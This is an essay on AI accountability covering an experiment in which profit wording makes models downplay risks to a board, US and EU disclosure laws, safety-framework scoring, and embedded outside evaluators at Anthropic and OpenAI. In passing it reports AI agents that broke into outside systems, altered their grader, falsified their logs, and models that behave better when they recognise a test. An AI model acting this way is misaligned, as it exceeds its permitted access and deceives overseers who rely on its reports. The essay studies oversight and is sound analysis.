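Companies now use AI systems to review internal documents and decide what deserves attention. A system that chooses which incident reports to send to the board does part of a manager's job, and its instructions can reflect the same commercial pressures that managers face.

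In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, MIT researcher Eric So (2026) tested this with eight models from different developers. Each model acted as a financial operations assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products, reporting to the finance chief and the board. It read one of three documents, each containing an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's own experts. In the first, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the threshold for reporting to the board. In the second, one shift had 7 of the 12 near misses while working only 20 percent of the hours, and a manager attributed this to the shift's good reporting culture. The third concerned a cleaning product that was borderline for an eye-irritation warning.

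In some trials, the instructions included a paragraph that made profit the model's primary objective and told the model not to escalate routine matters or miss serious risks. There were 3,600 trials, with 50 for each combination of three documents, three versions of the instructions and eight models.

The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials without the profit paragraph and in 60.5 percent with it. Judgments that dismissed the risk became 6.8 percentage points more common when the paragraph was included. The models mentioned the danger in more than 99 percent of their written reasoning, but with the profit paragraph they rated the same facts as less serious and more often used financial arguments to dismiss them. A third version of the instructions, which spelled out the consequences of both needless escalation and missed hazards, reduced the effect, but the models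 still recommended telling the board in only 66 percent of trials.

The warning against escalating routine matters could explain part of the drop. In a follow-up with four models, Eric So removed that warning, and a bare instruction to maximise profit still made risk-dismissing judgments 8.3 points more common. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety made almost no difference. The phrase "sound business judgment" had nearly as large an effect as the profit instruction, so a company could cause the problem with wording that sounds harmless. The follow-up measured how the models judged the risk, not how often they recommended telling the board, so we do not know how much of the 13.9-point drop came from the profit objective alone.

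The effect also varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often under the profit instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small preliminary test, making o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect to about 3 points. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiment used one document at a time and borderline cases that a careful person might or might not have escalated. When the danger was obvious, every model escalated it whatever its instructions. A board that hears about fewer borderline cases is not necessarily worse informed, because too many minor warnings can make a serious one easy to miss. But the profit objective also changed how the models described the danger, which is worrying because directors would probably take the description as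 a neutral summary. A company can check for this cheaply by running its old incident reports through the system with and without the commercial wording and having its internal auditors compare what would have reached the board.

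## What do disclosure duties change?

Disclosure duties require an AI company to tell its customers, investors or regulators about warnings that might otherwise go no further than its board. Outsiders can then compare the company's promises with its conduct, and the authorities can punish false statements, which are often easier to prove than the harm they concealed.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, but reports no such test in the next model's system card. Without a disclosure law, the developer could ignore a critic who pointed this out. Under California's SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or falsely claims to have followed it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes an exception for false statements that were made in good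 faith and were reasonable at the time.

### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says most of the developers concerned have signed it.

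The three state laws share most of their wording. Every developer they cover must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

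| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks | 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones |
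| What they publish | A safety framework and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary of an annual audit from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only when needed to reduce risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
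| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

Small differences in wording may matter in court. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" subjects such as cybersecurity. California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them, so New York's attorney general may find it easier to object to a vague framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers need not publish a framework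 under the Illinois law until 2028.

The European code relies more on the regulator than on the public. Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They publish only summaries, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they can skip even these if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". With the full report, the regulator can notice omissions that the public would miss, but the public cannot tell whether the regulator acted on them.

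Fines under the state laws are very small for companies of this size. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut New York's limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic earned about $850 million a week in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. The fines apply only to large developers. A smaller one must publish a report with each new model but pays no civil penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

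The executive described earlier would lose $20 million by admitting a fault and $80 million by being found out, so he keeps quiet if the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. A $1 million fine for concealment would lower that threshold only to 24.7 percent. The EU's maximum fine, which Wilson Sonsini set out in an August 2026 alert, would be about $1 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue. If he expected a fine that large, the threshold would fall below 2 percent.

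### Which incidents must a company report?

The state laws require developers to report narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or injury. Any harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must meet the same high threshold as in SB 53's whistleblower rules. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

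Under one category, a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

It is debatable whether these definitions would cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the deception category could apply. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that the agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the behaviour did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, and OpenAI's handling of its agents' messages on a German wiki showed how this can go wrong.

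The deadline also depends on when the reporting period starts. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, so it would have had until August 4 to report it, two weeks after it told the public. New York and Illinois start their 72-hour period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under that test, a regulator could ask whether OpenAI's staff already knew enough in late May, when they saw an agent using the internet without permission.

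Under the incident-reporting rules in the three laws, developers report to a state agency. The rules do not require them to tell the organisation whose systems their agents entered, although data-breach laws may. Australia's government might therefore have waited just as long to hear about the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

The European code looks better suited to a case like this. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also search press reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users a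 way to report them. These last two duties help companies detect incidents they would otherwise fail to report.

### How SaferAI scored the promises

A published promise helps outsiders only if they can tell when the company has broken it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it thought more important. It scored frameworks on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving 0 if the framework did not mention the subject, and a higher score for a firm commitment than for a phrase such as "we may consider".

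Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, the average of its scores for identifying risks (26), analysing them (21), treating them (41) and governance (49). OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

These scores are very low, but SaferAI chose a deliberately demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. A framework that combined the highest-scoring passage on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. For governance alone, it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments that other developers have already made.

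The frameworks lost many points for vague wording. None scored even 25 percent for stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk the company would accept. Google DeepMind's framework previously defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". People could have disputed how to measure a doubling, but without a number they can't show that a company has crossed the threshold.

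xAI went further. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI may have had another reason for the change, but it gave outsiders no clear justification.

SB 53 now requires a large developer to justify an important change of this kind, but the justification does not have to be good, and the developer can publish it up to 30 days after the change. A developer could loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have stopped, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

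Even a high score would be weak evidence of how a company behaves. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no test result would reach it before a disaster. A company with careful engineers would still score badly if its framework had little detail.

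The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, 21 percent to 20, but another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 because it also considered evidence such as safety research. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34 percent is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the pledge to pause.

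### Redactions and readers

Companies can choose what to emphasise even when they publish everything the law requires. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so a developer could truthfully report that its model stayed below every danger threshold without mentioning that it nearly reached two of them. Whether the summary was misleading would depend on its wording, and a prosecutor would need the full results to prove that it was.

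Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The cybersecurity exception is sensible, because a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help someone bypass it. The trade secret exception is easier to abuse, since a company could argue that almost any test result would be useful to its rivals. California does not assign anyone to routinely check whether redactions were necessary.

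The public will see even less of the incident reports, which all three states exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because these totals won't show which developers reported incidents, customers and investors won't be able to use them to choose between companies.

People can read a safety framework and still be unable to do anything about it. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and New York and Illinois explicitly rule out a new right for private citizens to sue. Customers who dislike a framework can switch to another company, but that option isn't available to others at risk, such as people who live near a hospital that an escaped AI agent might disable.

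Official enforcement is at an early stage. New York and Illinois cannot impose penalties until their laws take effect in January. In Europe, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025 and said it would continue them after gaining the power to impose fines. Private discussions can fix a problem faster than a court case, and developers may be more candid if they don't expect a fine. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is improving a company's conduct or being misled.

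The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

### Restaurant grades and surgeons' death rates

Other industries have tried disclosure for much longer, with mixed results. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. This seemed like an ideal case for disclosure, because diners could easily understand a letter grade and eat elsewhere if they disliked it.

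Later evidence casts doubt on the claim that the grades reduced illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell in other southern counties too, although they had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but higher inspection scores don't prove that fewer people fell ill. Similarly, an AI company's safety framework could score higher without its systems becoming any safer.

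Hospital reporting shows the risk of gaming more clearly. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery around 1990. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Some of the fall was probably real improvement, because hospitals with poor results had a strong reason to find out why.

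But a surgeon can also lower his death rate by turning away patients who are likely to die, since the adjustment never captures everything he can see. When Pennsylvania published similar figures, Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996) surveyed its heart doctors, and 63 percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. The economist David Dranove and colleagues (2003) later studied both states and found that the report cards raised spending and worsened health, especially for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

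If the public judged an AI developer by its test results, the developer could similarly drop the tests that its models tend to fail. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. If the public judged developers by their number of incidents instead, a developer could search less hard for incidents. The New York figures at least covered every hospital that did the operation and used the same definition of death. AI developers don't yet report results on a common set of tests, so a customer would struggle to compare them even if they all reported honestly.

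### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about the main risks to its business. US securities law has more force than the state AI laws because investors can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. If the document a company files before selling shares contains an important false statement or omission, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

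Securities law can apply to statements about safety. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. That is 200 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. The case also shows the limits of securities law, because the settlement came more than three years after the second crash, and shareholders ultimately bear the cost of a company's payment.

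Securities filings have already revealed information that AI laws do not require companies to disclose. Anthropic's listing documents are the source of much of what outsiders know about its founders' votes, its unfilled board seat and its commitments to suppliers. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the public has no comparable document from it.

But these filings protect people who lose money on shares. A harm that costs investors nothing may never appear in one, as with nearly all the social harms that Allmendinger and colleagues examined. The three state AI laws focus instead on deaths, injuries and property damage, and California and New York explicitly exclude a fall in share value from property damage.

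Lawyers also have an incentive to include very broad warnings. A company that tells investors its models "could cause serious harm" protects itself against some lawsuits without saying which model failed which test. Disclosure becomes useful when it is specific enough to be proven false. If Anthropic told investors that no model had failed a particular test in the past year, a leaked failure could expose it to a lawsuit, so its lawyers would probably advise against making the statement.

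### Publishing who can stop a release

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues that described the agents' falsified logs, proposes a different kind of disclosure. Each developer would publish a "governance map" naming who can stop the training or release of a model, who can overrule that person, and who is told when that happens. The map would take little work to produce, and outsiders currently have to piece this information together from charters, filings and press reports.

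Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies publish how many important decisions they recorded, how many of these were challenged, how many changed as a result and how many were stopped. A company that had never stopped anything would say so. For each new generation of models, companies would publish how long the system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They would also say in advance which checks they must finish before their next major step.

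A developer might disclose that it made 40 major decisions last year, and that staff challenged 12 of them, of which management changed 5 and stopped 1. This would show readers that objections sometimes succeed. If management had changed none of the 12, readers would have good reason to ask why. Neither set of figures would prove that the decisions were right, but both would be more informative than a promise to "consider" a pause.

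Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate these figures. A company might start timing the building work late, or record an objection only after making the decision. The number of stops is especially hard to interpret, because many stops could mean that supervisors are vigilant or that the engineers upstream are careless. They therefore consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative, though managers could inflate that number by inviting objections to trivial plans and then accepting them.

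Naming the person responsible may also make people too cautious or too concerned with appearances. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who protects his record by refusing sick patients, and recommend judging whether a decision was reasonable at the time instead of how it turned out. They would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior employees can object without damaging their careers. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

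The larger difficulty is that a published map doesn't give anybody new power. It might show that the chief executive can overrule every objection, but publishing it wouldn't stop him from doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and call publication only a first step, before contracts and laws that let an outsider stop a release. They argue that a company can take this step alone because doing so reveals nothing about how its models work and doesn't require the company to slow down.

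New York may be able to make some of this compulsory without a new law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the state office in charge of the act can add reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could start by requiring every large developer to report who has the authority to stop a release.

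## What do outside evaluators see and publish?

Developers write their own safety reports, so readers have to trust them to run the right tests and describe the results fairly. An outside evaluator can check both if the company lets it see enough. Until recently, evaluators usually had brief access to a nearly finished model before its release. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access that should come close to an employee's.

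### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, made before the model's release. It accessed the model through an API, as customers' software does, and tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated could solve, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

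Harder tasks would have helped with that problem, but a test of the finished model can miss others. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company's staff often use a model long before the public does, so the model could sabotage its successor before the evaluators arrive. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo points out that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

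A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

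Some evaluators have therefore asked to read the company's private documents. In March 2026, METR saw an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly. A second, harsher review examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, which Anthropic based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

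A reviewer can find flaws in a company's argument, but the company chooses what to include. An article listed in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes going further, with what it calls training-run assessments. Outsiders would examine saved versions of the model from different stages of training, the tasks it practised on, the reward signals that scored its answers, and how the developer responded to warning signs. An evaluator with these records could have questioned the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training before OpenAI launched the version that flattered users.

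### Anthropic's terms

In a September 12, 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and have company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

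Krywko writes that Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but said the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it.

Anthropic justifies this by saying it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, but the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the evaluator's independence matters a great deal. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

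Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, including attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

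### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise of employee-like access the same day. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing them early helps attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

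On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each covers a different subject.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

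Transluce will examine how OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI had to approve each staff member, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

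METR's first job is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR chooses what to look for and how. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of how well OpenAI monitors its models. These terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement at length.

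Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be valuable, but helping engineers debug a training run does not give the public an independent assessment of that run.

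| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | For METR, close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Who sets the questions | Amodei's promise covers safety practices, incidents and alignment in general | Each agreement fixes a subject; METR chooses its priorities within one training run |
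| Who pays | METR took no payment for its assessment of August to October 2026; Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Equity | Evaluators should hold none | OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods; Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest |
| Redaction | Sensitive, privileged or proprietary information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
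| Unfavourable findings | The company cannot redact a finding for this reason | The same for Apollo; Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's restriction on internal models is the most serious in the table, because internal models caused the trouble in 2026. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it can't tell the public, even in general terms. But it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which can halt a release.

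Other developers have outside testers too. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it said that the UK's AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo and other firms had independently assessed the model. These tests took place shortly before launch, and Apollo no longer considers such testing enough. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a developer could probably keep that pledge with pre-release tests alone.

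### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Many researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. She thinks interviews are essential because employees "tell you what you're missing".

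Her point fits what happened in 2026, when news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who resumed testing. An evaluator who could read staff messages or talk informally with an engineer who knew about the board might have told them, but one with access only to a single training run and a list of approved contacts probably would not have.

If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. A tester whose manager has suppressed her report therefore can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers would then know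 only that some information was missing.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says it is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz accepts they plausibly do, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

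Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he is not neutral, but he knows what those investigators needed. Transluce, which has good reason to be polite to OpenAI, also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. On the ordinary meaning of Altman's words, OpenAI has not yet kept his promise.

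The evaluators had decent reasons to accept anyway. They will see material that OpenAI has rarely shown to outsiders, and Transluce and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a fuller assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. Apollo regards its right to explain the limits of its work as essential, because readers who know what Apollo could not see are less likely to mistake a narrow result for a general assurance of safety. If all four had refused, OpenAI might have used friendlier evaluators or none, since no law required it to accept any.

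Some limits on access are also justified, because evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. A thief who reached unreleased models through an evaluator could do far more harm. But this risk is a stronger reason to restrict copies of a model than to restrict conversations with it, which OpenAI could allow on its own premises.

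The limits may already be affecting the work. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

### What counts as an answer?

How much access evaluators need depends on the question they are trying to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, as auditors do in other dangerous industries. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

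A single clear example would disprove that claim, but supporting it takes far more evidence. Suppose a model attempts subversion in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, and an evaluator who always recognises it reads the records of 10,000 tasks chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one attempt is about 10 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the evaluator would have to read about 300,000 records. With narrow access, "we found nothing" may be true but provide little evidence for the claim, so evaluators should also report how much they searched.

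Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, doubts that verification is the right goal for now. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A model may score well on an alignment test because the company trained it, perhaps unintentionally, to pass that test. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can.

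Published evidence is useful in ways that a verdict alone is not. Rival companies can learn from it how a safeguard works in detail, which they need to know to copy it. Scientists outside the industry can use it to form their own view, and they would lose from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from fast development. Readers can also use it to judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

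Apollo's claims and Cotra's investigations can work together. A claim commits the company to something specific that could prove false, and open-ended work can uncover a danger that the company never thought to make a claim about. But if a company grants access only to the records relevant to an agreed claim, it prevents evaluators from finding most of the problems that nobody expected.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

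The best test so far is METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. Developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI, and if this speeds up progress too much, safety work may not have time to keep up. METR had a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending on October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

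This still fell slightly short of what Amodei had promised. Anthropic announced employee-like access after nine of the eleven weeks had passed, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

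When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

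AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

METR also compared its findings with the risk report Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

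The public sentence was defensible as a summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic worded the public report with its customers or investors in mind, but the report understated a danger, which is the kind of error one would expect from a company under commercial pressure.

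Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered the difference without reading both versions. Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish an embarrassing comparison, so in this case Anthropic followed its rule against suppressing unfavourable findings. But the correction didn't come until November 5, when the August wording had been public for more than two months.

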